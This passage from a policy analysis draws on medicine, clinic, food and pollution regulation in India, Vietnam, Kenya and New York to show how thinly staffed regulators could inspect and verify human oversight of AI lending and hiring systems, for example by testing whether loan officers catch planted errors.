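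The state disputes that explanation. It told the auditors in August 2022 that it had recruited 45 inspectors the year before and was now meeting its targets. NDTV's *Tamil Nadu Government Shifts Blame To AIADMK Over Drug Test Shortfalls* reported that after the deaths the state denied having a shortage, cited 90 new inspectors, and blamed the previous state government and the national regulator, which it said had missed inspections. But The South First's *Leaking equipment and non-pharma materials* reported that many inspector posts and several senior ones, including the director's, were vacant in October 2025.

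Vacancies alone can't explain why this factory went unvisited. Even in 2020–21 the inspectors made more than 60,000 visits, and one more would have covered it. If the state was meeting its targets by 2022, it did so in years when no inspector visited the factory. The totals cover all licensed premises, including pharmacies and wholesalers. A target that counts a corner pharmacy the same as a factory supplying hundreds of pharmacies probably encourages inspectors to choose pharmacies, which are quicker to visit.

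Tamil Nadu acted quickly once it was alerted. Madhya Pradesh's regulator contacted the state at 3.37 pm on 1 October 2025, a public holiday, and a team began investigating at 4.00 pm. Inspectors went on to record 364 violations, including materials unfit for medicines and leaking equipment, which can be noticed without rare expertise.

Testing samples from shops could also have exposed the syrup, since nearly half of the liquid was the solvent, but only if inspectors had picked a bottle from the contaminated batch. Suppose companies sell 20,000 batches a year in a state and inspectors aim to test 1,000 of them at random. Any one bad batch has a 5% chance of being selected if they meet that target and a 2.5% chance if they test only half as many, so they would probably miss it either way. The laboratory result may also arrive after children have drunk the syrup. Sampling is therefore much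 better for estimating how common bad medicines are than for stopping a particular one.

Afterwards, police arrested Sresan's owner. The central government ordered risk-based inspections of 19 factories in six states, according to SuperKalam's *Cough syrup deaths*. National test reports for October 2025 listed 211 substandard products, and two more children's liquid medicines failed tests in Tamil Nadu that month, according to The South First's *After Coldrif, October testing reports reveal two more cough syrups failed*. In December, Tamil Nadu's laboratories flagged 24 substandard cough syrups, including another Sresan product, according to The South First's *Tamil Nadu flags 24 substandard cough syrups* (2026). These results don't necessarily mean that quality was getting worse, because laboratories that test more syrups will find more bad ones.

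An AI authority could easily repeat Tamil Nadu's mistake by setting a target for the total number of visits. Its inspectors could meet the target at small lenders and never visit the bank that scores half the country's loan applications. A better measure would be the share of affected people whose deployer was inspected in the past year. The authority could also publish a list of large deployers with their last inspection dates, which would make a 14-year gap hard to miss. This is an inference from one disaster, and the authority would need a register to build the list from.

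### A failure rate of 0.45%

Between January 2024 and June 2025, inspectors from Vietnam's health ministry tested nearly 34,000 medicine samples, and about 150 (0.45%) failed. A deputy minister told lawmakers that this was far below WHO's 2017 estimate of 10% for low- and middle-income countries, according to Việt Nam News' *Counterfeit medicine rate reduced, but risks persist* (2025).

Vietnam's medicines may well be good. The deputy minister said that the rate of counterfeit and substandard medicines had fallen from over 10% in the early 1990s to below 2% in recent years, which is plausible for a growing economy with better factories. WHO's 10% figure is also an average over many countries, so the rate in any one of them could differ.

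But inspectors who look in the wrong places will also report a low rate. If they had drawn all 34,000 samples at random from the medicines patients take, the true rate would almost certainly lie between 0.38% and 0.52%, but a sample that isn't random doesn't support such a narrow range, however large it is. The place of purchase seems to matter a good deal in Vietnam, because inspectors had found no counterfeits in hospitals or clinics in recent years but kept finding them in shops and online.

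An invented example shows how much the choice of samples can change the result:

| Where patients get the medicine | Share that is bad | Share of samples | Share of patients' purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 0.1% | 80% | 50% |
| Pharmacies | 1% | 19% | 40% |
| Online sellers | 10% | 1% | 10% |

The inspectors in this example would report a failure rate of 0.37%. The rate among the medicines patients get would be 1.45%, almost four times as high, even though every laboratory test was correct.

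There are other reasons for caution about the Vietnamese figure. The People's Army Newspaper reported that the health minister, Đào Hồng Lan, complained that many localities had not carried out legally required market inspections effectively. She also told lawmakers that staff were short, and that communes relied on their cultural and social divisions and local health stations to oversee medicines and food. The hearing followed the exposure by investigators of fake milk and other falsified products, so lawmakers had good reason to ask whether inspectors were missing others.

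Officals also reported inspecting more than 600,000 facilities nationwide, finding nearly 10,000 violations and imposing fines of just over 51 billion dong (US$1.9 million). That is a violation rate of under 2% and an average fine of about US$190. Either nearly all the facilities were complying or many of the visits were too brief to find much, and we can't tell which from the totals.

An AI authority will face the same problem if it reports that, say, only 1% of inspected banks had nominal oversight. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how inspectors chose the banks and what share of nominal oversight they can detect. Choosing some banks at random solves the selection problem. To check detection, the authority could send a second team, without telling it the first team's findings, to run a seeded-error test at a few banks that passed. If the loan officers there catch almost none of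 the errors, the first team missed nominal oversight and the 1% figure is too low.

### Clinic inspections in Kenya

Tamil Nadu's auditors found that the state passed a law regulating private clinics in 1997 but didn't write the rules needed to enforce it until 2018. Only one in five African countries regularly inspects health facilities, according to Amy Dolinger, a World Bank analyst quoted in Exemplars in Global Health's *Kenya shows how clear regulations and regular inspections improve quality*.

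Kenya, a lower-middle-income country, used to inspect about 4% of its health facilities a year. It then agreed to test a stricter system in a randomised trial, described in *Randomized Regulation* (Bedoya, Das and Dolinger, 2022). The researchers worked with the health ministry in three counties with 1,348 facilities, from one-room clinics to hospitals. They grouped these into 273 local markets and randomly assigned whole markets, because closing one clinic sends its patients to another nearby. In 90 markets, government inspectors visited every facility they could reach. In another 96, they also posted the results publicly as a grade from A to D. The other 87 markets carried on as before.

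Inspectors scored each facility on a published checklist, whose full version had 471 items. A facility that had no licence or scored below 10% was supposed to close at once. One scoring 11–40% had three months to improve before the next inspection, and one scoring 41–60% had six. Facilities above 60% faced no threat of closure, but only about 3% of all facilities scored that high at the start.

The inspections ran for 13 months, ending in December 2017. A separate survey team scored the facilities some months later, so the results don't rely on the inspectors' marks. The average score was 35.5% in the other markets and 5.2 percentage points higher in the inspected ones, a gain of about 15%. Private facilities improved by 19% and public ones by 7%, without extra funding.

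Most of the gain came from existing facilities improving rather than from bad ones closing. Facilities mainly improved their buildings, equipment and supplies, even though they could have raised their scores more cheaply by printing and posting one-page procedures. The researchers found no fall in the use of health care and no significant rise in what the average patient paid.

Closing a facility took an average of 70 days, although the plan allowed one day. The government closed 24% of private facilities in the inspected markets at some point, but many reopened, most of them still unlicensed. The public grades made no difference to the scores, perhaps because few patients noticed the grades.

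Each visit, including those to enforce warnings and closures, cost US$165, or US$495 per facility for three visits. Bedoya and colleagues estimate that a larger programme could cut this to US$95 a visit, and an independent team put it at US$103. By comparison, a mentoring programme for private clinics in Tanzania cost more than US$8,000 per facility and achieved a smaller improvement.

Kenya's results are much more encouraging than Gujarat's, where doubling factory inspections did very little. One likely reason is that Kenyan facilities went from almost no inspections to about two in a year, while Gujarat's plants were already getting more than one. Kenyan facilities also knew what inspectors would check and what each score would lead to, whereas Gujarat's board usually took no action. The Kenyan inspectors were also unusually good, as the programme trained and tested candidates and kept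 the best 12, and there were few complaints of corruption. A regulator that takes whoever another ministry can spare is unlikely to get the same result.

The deterrence formula doesn't explain the Kenyan results very well. Among private facilities, those least likely to face closure improved the most. Bedoya and colleagues suspect that better clinics invested to stay ahead of improving rivals, though they admit the trial wasn't designed to test this. Facilities may also have overestimated the threat of closure because the system was new. If so, the effect could fade as they learn how slowly closures happen. The trial showed no sign of fading, since the facilities that had been in the programme longest had gained the most.

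For human oversight, how staff behaved matters more than the rise in scores. Inspections improved the clinics' equipment, but when the researchers watched staff treat patients in 19,178 clinical interactions at the end of the trial, they found no significant change in how well staff followed infection-control practices such as washing their hands. Before the trial, staff had followed the hand-hygiene rules only 2% of the time. These observations did not count towards the inspection score.

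If inspectors score a bank on its override buttons and training records, the bank might likewise improve both without its loan officers reading files any more carefully, so inspectors would need to score the review itself. This is an inference from the Kenyan result, and it depends on review being a habit, like hand-washing, that better equipment alone doesn't change.

Kenya's inspection costs are harder to apply to AI. At Kenyan prices, visiting each of 2,400 deployers once a year would cost about US$396,000, which a middle-income state could afford. But on average only six Kenyan inspectors were working at any time, and by a rough calculation each completed more than 200 inspections a year, many of them at tiny clinics. An inspector who has to read decision logs and test loan officers will complete far fewer.

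### Borrowing another regulator's approval

A small medicines regulator can save a lot of work through reliance, which means using a stronger regulator's assessment instead of repeating it. If a company wants to sell a cancer drug in Ghana that the European regulator has already approved, Ghana's officials can confirm that the product is the same, read the European assessment and use it to decide whether to approve or refuse the drug.

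WHO runs a procedure that helps regulators do this. Between 2021 and 2025, the median time to register a medicine this way ranged from 76 to 131 working days, including the company's response time (WHO, 2026). The fastest registration took five working days. Forty-one regulators have joined a similar scheme for diagnostic tests, for which WHO reported 38 registrations, which took an average of 71 days each.

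WHO also tells regulators which other authorities' work it considers good enough to use. In July 2026 it published its first interim list for medical devices, which names 12 authorities (Eglovitch, 2026, *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators*). An authority that relies on the list remains responsible for how it uses it (WHO, 2026), even if it ends up approving a bad device.

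Relying on another regulator's work mostly replaces the dossier review, and sometimes a foreign factory inspection. It would not have stopped Coldrif, an Indian company's syrup that poisoned children in India. But a regulator that spends less time repeating foreign reviews can send more staff to factories that no foreign regulator visits.

### What a foreign AI assessment would leave out

An AI authority could similarly accept a system that a European assessor has already checked. This is an inference from medicines, because there is little experience of it with AI. Its success would depend on whether a real foreign assessment exists, whether the local system is the one that was assessed, and how much of the risk comes from the product itself.

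Regulators may have no outside assessment of loan-scoring systems to rely on, because European providers will certify their own. A regulator in Accra or Hanoi that accepted the European declaration would be trusting the company's word. Reliance makes more sense for AI in medical devices, many of which need an outside assessment in Europe. WHO's list of device regulators could be a useful starting point for that.

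An AI system may also change between approval and local use. A pill from an approved factory is the same in Lyon and Lagos, but a bank may retrain a credit model on its own customers or set a different cut-off for refusals. Even an unchanged model can make more errors on people with irregular incomes or patchy records. The local regulator should at least require the provider to measure the error rate again on local applicants.

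The most serious gap is at the deployer. A foreign assessor can check that the screen shows the evidence behind a score, that the override and stop buttons work, that the system keeps a log and that the instructions are clear. But she can't check how many files a loan officer at a bank in another country handles per day, whether the officer has been trained, or what the officer's manager says when the officer disagrees with the software. The bank is like a pharmacy that mixes a medicine from an approved powder. The patient also depends on the mixing, which the approval doesn't cover.

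Suppose reviewers in a foreign trial spend fifteen minutes on each file and catch 80% of an AI system's errors. A local bank buys the same system under the same certificate, but gives its officers forty seconds per file, and they catch 20%. If the system makes errors in 2% of 50,000 files, the foreign reviewers would miss 200 of the 1,000 errors and the bank's officers would miss 800. These figures are invented, but nothing in the certificate would rule them out.

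A foreign assessment therefore misses most of what determines whether the human-oversight duty works. It can cover more when the provider builds good conditions for oversight into the product. For example, a system could require the officer to record her own decision before it shows the score, and a foreign assessor can test that feature. A timer that delays the "confirm" button is weaker, since the officer can just wait.

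The approval could also come with conditions of use, much as a medicine's label gives a storage temperature. The assessor would record the conditions under which reviewers caught errors in testing, such as a maximum of 30 files a day, two days of training and access to the applicant's documents. A local inspector could then check whether the bank meets those conditions. The inspector would not need to understand machine learning, and would have something more specific to enforce than the word "effectively".

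The bank should also have to pass a local test of whether its officers catch planted errors, because meeting the conditions wouldn't prove that they do. It should have to pass before it uses the system on real applicants, and again after any big change to the model or workload. The foreign assessor could supply the method and some of the planted errors. The local regulator would need to add others that reflect local payslips, names and debts, and keep those secret from the bank. Central bank examiners who already visit lenders could run the test with a short guide and a specialist on the phone.

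Relying on foreign assessments could free some of the staff time this requires. Suppose a full review of a system's technical file takes 30 staff days, while checking a foreign assessment takes five. An authority that handles 40 such systems a year would save 1,000 staff days. At ten staff days per visit, that would allow 100 visits on top of the 120 that the authority in the earlier example could already make. The real gain would be smaller, because some of the people who read technical files would need retraining before they could question a loan officer. There would be no gain if the finance ministry treated the saving as a reason to cut staff.

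## What happens when companies certify themselves

In the last example, an official needed five days to check a foreign assessment of an AI system. Accepting a company's own declaration takes almost no time, but whether the state benefits depends on what the company has to declare and what happens after it signs.

### The bargain

Self-certification lets a company sell a product without waiting for the state to check it. In return, the company promises that its declaration is true and accepts that officials may check it later. Nguyen Si Dung, a former deputy head of the office of Vietnam's National Assembly, wrote in VietNamNet that the system relies on trust and responsibility. Companies disclose information about their products, and agencies watch for violations.

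Self-certification can work if later checks are frequent and cover the things a company might lie about. If checks are rare, it tends to fail in stages. For example, one maker of milk powder might buy good ingredients and pay a laboratory to test them, while a rival buys cheaper powder, prints the same claims on the tin and files the same form. Their entries in the register look identical. After two years without a visit, the rival concludes that no inspector is coming and launches fifty more products. The honest company loses sales and starts to wonder why it pays for better ingredients. Meanwhile, the regulator has a full register and hardly any recorded violations, which makes it hard to persuade a finance ministry to pay for more inspectors.

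Suppose 200 out of 1,000 products have false declarations and the regulator tests 20 products a year at random. On average, it will find four of the 200 and leave 196 on sale. If its laboratory doesn't test for what the companies lied about, it will find none, and its annual report will show full compliance.

### 573 kinds of milk powder

Vietnam has regulated most of its food through company self-declaration under Decree 15/2018. The country's AI law uses the same model for most high-risk systems, so the decree's record is relevant to AI oversight.

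In April 2025 police detained eight people connected with Rance Pharma and Hacofood, two companies that had put 573 fake milk powders on the market over about four years. VietNamNet reported that the companies had taken nearly 500 billion dong (around US$20 million) from consumers. They marketed the powders for infants, pregnant women and people with chronic illnesses, and advertised ingredients such as bird's nest and cordyceps, a fungus used in traditional medicine.

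*Fake Milk, Fake Medicine, and the Endless Blame Game* (Bảo Lâm, 2025) describes two parent companies and nine subsidiaries that declared and registered hundreds of products, with 215 files in Vinh Phuc province between 2021 and 2023. Companies in the case declared another 305 products in Hoa Binh province.

A declaration under Decree 15 had to include basic safety tests for contaminants such as bacteria or heavy metals, but not a test of nutritional content, according to Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam faces scrutiny over fake milk and lax food safety rules* (2025). A powder free of contaminants could therefore pass with very little of what was listed on its label. Later analysis found that many of the products had less than 70% of the substances on their labels, the threshold below which Vietnamese law treats a product as fake. Dang Trung Kien, a deputy director of both companies, told police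 that they tested only for microbiological safety and almost never tested nutrients.

Registration with officials failed too. A company has to register foods for medical use, special diets and children under three rather than just self-declare them, which means giving a local authority recent safety tests and scientific evidence for the claimed benefits. Kien said the local agency had guided the companies on testing during registration, so officials handled at least some of the products and didn't catch the missing nutrients either.

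Other companies avoided registration by self-declaring products that belonged in the stricter categories. Tran Viet Nga, then head of Vietnam's food safety authority, complained about this in an article for the country's chamber of commerce (VCCI, 2025). Self-declaring these products is like an AI provider putting its system in the wrong risk class.

### Three violations in 235 facilities

In 2024 Hoa Binh's health department carried out 15 rounds of inspections, visited 235 facilities and found three violations. The department's director, Bui Thu Hang, later explained that inspectors checked production conditions and took samples only for microbiological tests, so they could not identify counterfeits. They checked quality only after a complaint from the public.

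VietNamNet also reported results from An Giang, a southern province that inspected businesses in the weeks after the scandal broke:

| Inspections | Facilities | Violations | Violations per 100 facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoa Binh, 2024 | 235 | 3 | 1 |
| An Giang, milk businesses, from April 2025 | 37 | 5 | 14 |
| An Giang, medicines, cosmetics and functional foods, from April 2025 | 86 | 25 | 29 |
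| An Giang, other food facilities, from April 2025 | 43 | 9 | 21 |

The provinces may have different industries, and An Giang's inspectors probably went to the places they suspected most. The outlet also presents An Giang's results as an example of what unannounced visits can find. Still, a gap this large makes it hard to read Hoa Binh's three violations as evidence that 232 facilities were complying.

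The inspection rules explain some of the gap. Officials told VietNamNet that agencies could plan only one inspection a year of any facility or issue, and that they told businesses about it in advance. Agencies needed grounds, such as a complaint, for a surprise visit. If a sample was clean, the agency had to pay for the test, and milk tests are expensive. An agency with a small budget therefore had good reason not to test a product unless it was already fairly sure the product would fail.

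Checks were also harder because the companies declared products in Hoa Binh but made and sold them elsewhere, so the officials who held the paperwork had no tins on local shelves to test. Some businesses had dissolved by the time an inspector arrived. Nguyen proposed making officials where a product is sold responsible for later checks, and building a national database to flag companies that often change their legal identity or file an unusual number of declarations. A single query might have found a group with 215 files in one province, though someone would still have had to follow it up.

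It isn't clear how much of this was due to thin capacity. Hang said her department might not dare to act even on a suspicion, because it lacked money and staff. The health minister, Đào Hồng Lan, accepted that three to five officers can't inspect tens of thousands of products, but said Vietnam had over 2,000 inspectors and blamed poor coordination. Both could be right, since a large national total doesn't help a province with only a handful of inspectors.

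### Whose job was it?

After the arrests, the Ministry of Industry and Trade said that the 2018 decree made the Ministry of Health responsible. The Ministry of Health issued a statement about "coordinating" with other agencies. In Hanoi, where the companies operated, the trade department also deferred to the health authorities, and a health official said that tests in 2023 and 2024 had found no violations. Bảo Lâm writes that the companies had operated for years without a single inspection. If the official was right but the tests covered only contaminants, they would have revealed little about whether the milk was genuine.

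The officials may all have been following the rules. One told Việt Nam News that the missing nutrient tests were "not a regulatory breach". In October 2022, a Communist Party directive had called for a single food safety agency, but a lack of resources had stalled the plan.

Vietnam's AI law also divides inspection among a lead ministry, other ministries and provincial governments. If a software company in one province sells a lending system to banks in thirty others, someone needs to decide in advance which office will inspect the banks.

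### The decree is still in force

The government tried to tighten the food rules in January 2026 with Decree 46/2026 and a companion resolution. They set stricter requirements for declaring, registering and importing food, and took effect immediately. The Saigon Times reported that companies would have had to file a new declaration when a product's main ingredients changed, and to disclose their declarations when selling online.

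Importers soon ran into trouble with inspections at customs, according to Tilleke & Gibbins, and the government suspended both measures on 4 February, nine days after issuing the decree. VietNamNet's *Government suspends new food safety decree until mid April* (2026) reported that the suspension was to last until 15 April. But on 6 April the Government of Vietnam's *Resolution 15/2026/NQ-CP* (2026) extended it until an amended food safety law takes effect, and kept Decree 15/2018 in force until then.

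The April resolution addresses the main gap. It requires provinces to make the offices that receive declarations budget for sampling products for quality as well as safety, starting with products for children, pregnant women, the elderly and patients. This sampling could matter more than a new form if the provinces can fund it.

In September, legislators discussed a draft of the new law that included a single focal point for food safety (Việt Nam News, *Legislators move to overhaul food safety law with single focal point*, 2026). In October, a deputy health minister still described the revision as a proposal. It would simplify the rules for low-risk products and require stricter declarations, assessments and later checks for risky ones (Việt Nam News, *Việt Nam to revise food safety law with risk-based, supply-chain approach*, 2026).

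A separate proposal would raise food safety fines tenfold, to as much as US$38,000 for an individual (Tuoi Tre News, *Vietnam proposes 10-fold increase in food safety fines*, 2026). The milk ring took in about US$20 million, so even the new maximum would be around 0.2% of that. Prison is probably the bigger deterrent for anyone running a fraud on this scale.

### What an AI declaration could leave out

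Applying the milk case to AI is an inference that depends mainly on whether AI declarations have the same gap, and they easily could. A provider can truthfully declare that its lending system has an override button, a log and instructions for a supervisor. These are worth having, as clean milk is, but they don't show whether the supervisor catches errors. The equivalent of the missing nutrient test would be a seeded-error test, which plants known errors among the supervisor's cases and counts how many the supervisor catches.

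Self-certification should be easier to enforce with banks than with the milk companies. A bank holds a licence and can't easily dissolve itself and reappear under nine other names. The milk ring also knew its product was fake, whereas a bank with nominal oversight may sincerely believe its own declaration. If so, a bad test result might be enough to change its behaviour. But a small software company that sells systems to lenders is harder to keep track of than a bank and has less to lose.

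### New York's hiring law

The best direct evidence on what companies do when an AI rule lets them judge how it applies to them comes from New York City. The city's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that screen job applicants or candidates for promotion, though it doesn't require human oversight. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it each year for race and gender bias. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify the applicants. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

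Employers don't certify the audit themselves, but they do decide whether they need one. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the three ways a tool can qualify:

- The employer relies exclusively on the tool's output.
- It gives that output more weight than any other criterion.
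- It uses the output to overrule a conclusion that a person or other evidence had supported.

Two employers can use identical software and have different duties. An employer that says its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several needs no audit. As with bank lending on Vietnam's high-risk list, whether the law applies depends on how a person uses the score, and the company is the first to describe that use.

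For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, as job seekers might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They and the researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit.

Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from those 14 employers without knowing how many of the 267 the law covered. If it covered only those 14, every covered employer had published its audit. If it covered half of the 267, about 10% had. The study calls this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be hiding a bad result. The researchers also wrote to employers,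 and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. Some may well have been right. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs, so the law had changed at least one employer's behaviour.

The audits that employers did publish looked surprisingly good. They report an impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators often treat anything lower as a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the study were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

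Employers have a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them, and those with the worst results have the most to gain. A bad ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination, while the city is unlikely to penalize them and can charge at most US$1,500 per violation per day.

Few more audits appeared over time. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports finding 116 by November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue, although an industry report found that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, and some of the companies may not hire in New York. The city keeps no central collection of audits, so the researchers had to search for each one, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the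 same web address.

### What the state auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the law's first two years and called the city's enforcement ineffective. The DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Researchers already knew that these companies had published audits, so the companies were probably among the city's more careful employers. The review didn't cover employers that had published no audits, where a regulator would expect to find most of the violations.

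The DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That lack of evidence means little, because a department that waits for complaints, misses most of the calls and can't tell which employers the law covers would see none whether or not employers were complying.

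*Null Compliance* says the law gives the DCWP no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller's audit, as Timko and Schmidt summarise it, says proactive enforcement is allowed but rare. The DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and will improve how it handles complaints and reviews audits. But it refused to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully all the potential violations the auditors had identified.

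New York is one of the richest cities in the world, so low income can't be the only cause of weak enforcement. The DCWP may have been short of staff, but it didn't use its own investigation workbook or consult specialists at the city's Office of Technology and Innovation who could have helped it judge the audits. A middle-income state that hires three AI specialists could make the same mistake. The city also relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use (City & State, 2026), so the problem of self-reporting isn't confined to private employers.

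*Null Compliance* recommends defining coverage by a system's purpose, so that any tool that scores or ranks job applicants would be covered, however the employer claims to use it. It also suggests a common repository for the audits. An AI regulator could go further and require a one-page filing from every company that uses software to score loan applicants, including those that claim an exemption. The regulator would then have a list of the companies claiming exemptions and their stated reasons, and could visit a few of them.

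### The case for letting companies certify themselves

A regulator with a dozen officials may still have no better option than self-certification. Suppose companies bring 400 high-risk AI systems to market each year and a full official review takes 30 staff days. Reviewing them all would take 12,000 staff days, or 60 people working 200 days a year. Twelve officials who did nothing else could review 80 systems, leaving the other 320 waiting or, more likely, in use without approval. Under self-certification, the same officials could review 20 randomly chosen declarations in 600 days and spend the remaining 1,800 visiting deployers, where human oversight takes place.

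A state can quickly get into difficulty when it adds checks that its officials can't carry out. Vietnam introduced stricter food rules by decree and suspended them just over a week later.

Official approval can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to staffing, such as companies bribing officials to sign. In January 2026 a court convicted 34 former officials and staff of Vietnam's food safety authority of taking bribes, according to Việt Nam News' *Former food safety chiefs handed lengthy prison sentences over bribery*. They included Tran Viet Nga, who had written about dishonest companies for VCCI seven months earlier. Việt Nam News' *Former health officials receive reduced jail terms in bribery appeal* (2026) reports that an appeal court cut dozens of the sentences in May.

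A signed declaration also has some legal value. An inspector may struggle to prove that a bank's oversight isn't "effective", but she can prove that a specific statement is false. If a bank declares that its loan officers caught 60% of planted errors and a new test finds that they catch 15%, she has a strong case. She has almost no case if the bank declares only that its oversight is suitable for the level of risk. The regulator can make self-certification much more useful just by requiring specific, testable claims on the form.

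### When self-regulation is more than symbolic

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when companies keep such promises. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, and looked at which ones followed through after committing to regulate themselves. Three things mattered:

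- Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely.
- They were also more likely to do so if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions.
- Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through.

The first two findings can both be true, because a company can be used to regular inspections without anyone having threatened it into signing a particular promise. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement based on deterrence.

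Applying this to AI in a middle-income state is again an inference. It assumes that banks there respond to scrutiny roughly as American factories did in the 1990s and, less plausibly, that a declaration required by law works like a voluntary commitment.

A state with thin capacity almost by definition cannot meet the close-watching condition across the whole economy, but it might in one sector. If inspectors visited the ten largest lenders every quarter, each lender would know that its rivals were being watched too, and self-certification could be credible. It would be much less credible among thousands of small employers that rent hiring software and never see an inspector.

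The condition about threats is hard for any legal duty to meet, because the law already threatens a fine. A regulator could still leave room for voluntary promises, for example by inviting banks to publish the share of planted errors that their officers catch, a year or two before making the test compulsory. The banks that accepted would probably be the better ones, so the results wouldn't represent the industry, but they would show what a decent score looks like.

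A company's record is the easiest of the three to use. A new AI authority has no records of its own, but the central bank knows which lenders have broken its rules, and a consumer or data protection agency may know about other companies. The authority could require an outside assessment from companies with a bad record and let the rest certify themselves. It would have to track owners as well as companies, because people who can file through eleven companies can set up another with a clean record.

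## Why it matters who pays the auditor

A third-party auditor is a private body, separate from the company and the regulator, hired to check the company's compliance. States with too few inspectors favor such auditors because companies can pay for them. But an audit helps only if the auditor reports what it finds, and a company with a bad record has the strongest reason to hire an auditor that won't.

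India is relying heavily on private auditors. In March 2025, 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at its state pollution boards were vacant, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). The government said recruitment needed official approval and some posts attracted no suitable candidates. That August it issued rules for a national system of private environmental auditors, partly to make up for the missing staff.

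When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, an auditor who reports a violation may lose the client, while one known for leniency attracts more. Even without a bribe, an auditor can skip the measurements, write down acceptable numbers and charge less than an honest rival.

### Gujarat's old audit system

The best evidence on this comes from the pollution board in the Indian state of Gujarat, the same board that doubled its inspections to little effect. In 1995 farmers took the state to court over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, as 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) recounts. The High Court then required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit.

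The plants hired and paid their own auditors, though the scheme had sensible safeguards. Each audit team needed four qualified members and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not keep the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and sent the board a report. They could lose their certificate for a false report.

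The board, the plants and the auditors all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the reports were unreliable (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000–15,000 rupees (US$200–300). The average price was about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the readings.

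The board gave the reports only a cursory review. According to a teaching case by Pande (2016), one of the researchers, manufacturers complained in court that the audits were useless because the board did nothing with them. In 2010 the High Court kept the scheme but ordered the board to follow up on the auditors' findings.

### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered all 473 plants that appeared to need a private audit in Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed under the old one. The new system had five parts:

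- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors, using money raised for the study.
- The fee was fixed at 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a typical audit and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges did back-checks, repeating a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning the plant. They measured the same pollutants at the same spots, typically about ten days after the auditor.
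- In the second year, auditors earned more for accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors didn't know this would happen. The researchers could then compare an auditor's reading with a second one from the same plant. To find out whether pollution itself had changed, they ran a separate survey about six months after the last audits and took samples at 408 plants.

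### Readings just under the limit

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust and soot from boiler chimneys. The back-checks found that 59% did, so a regulator who trusted the auditors' reports would have missed most of the violations.

The auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range. Some plants were much cleaner than their reports claimed. This suggests that auditors often invented a safe number just under the limit, which takes no effort, as well as covering up for dirty plants. A plant that had paid for clean chimneys therefore looked no better on paper than one that hadn't.

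Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system wrongly passed about 29% of readings. The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so better incentives, rather than better auditors, seem to explain most of the change. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system still put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

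A blog post by gulzar05 (2015) objected that nobody needed a long and expensive experiment to learn that independent auditors do better than auditors whom the plants choose and pay. Some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works such as school buildings. The objection is fair about the direction of the result, but a regulator deciding whether to pay for reform also needs to know how bad the old reports are and whether honest ones change what factories do. The blogger accepted that the study helped overcome resistance inside the board.

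### Cleaner plants, but mostly the dirtiest ones

Average emissions from plants under the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution could be due to chance.

The average also depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme values, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. But they had reason to think the high readings were real, because those plants had long records of violations.

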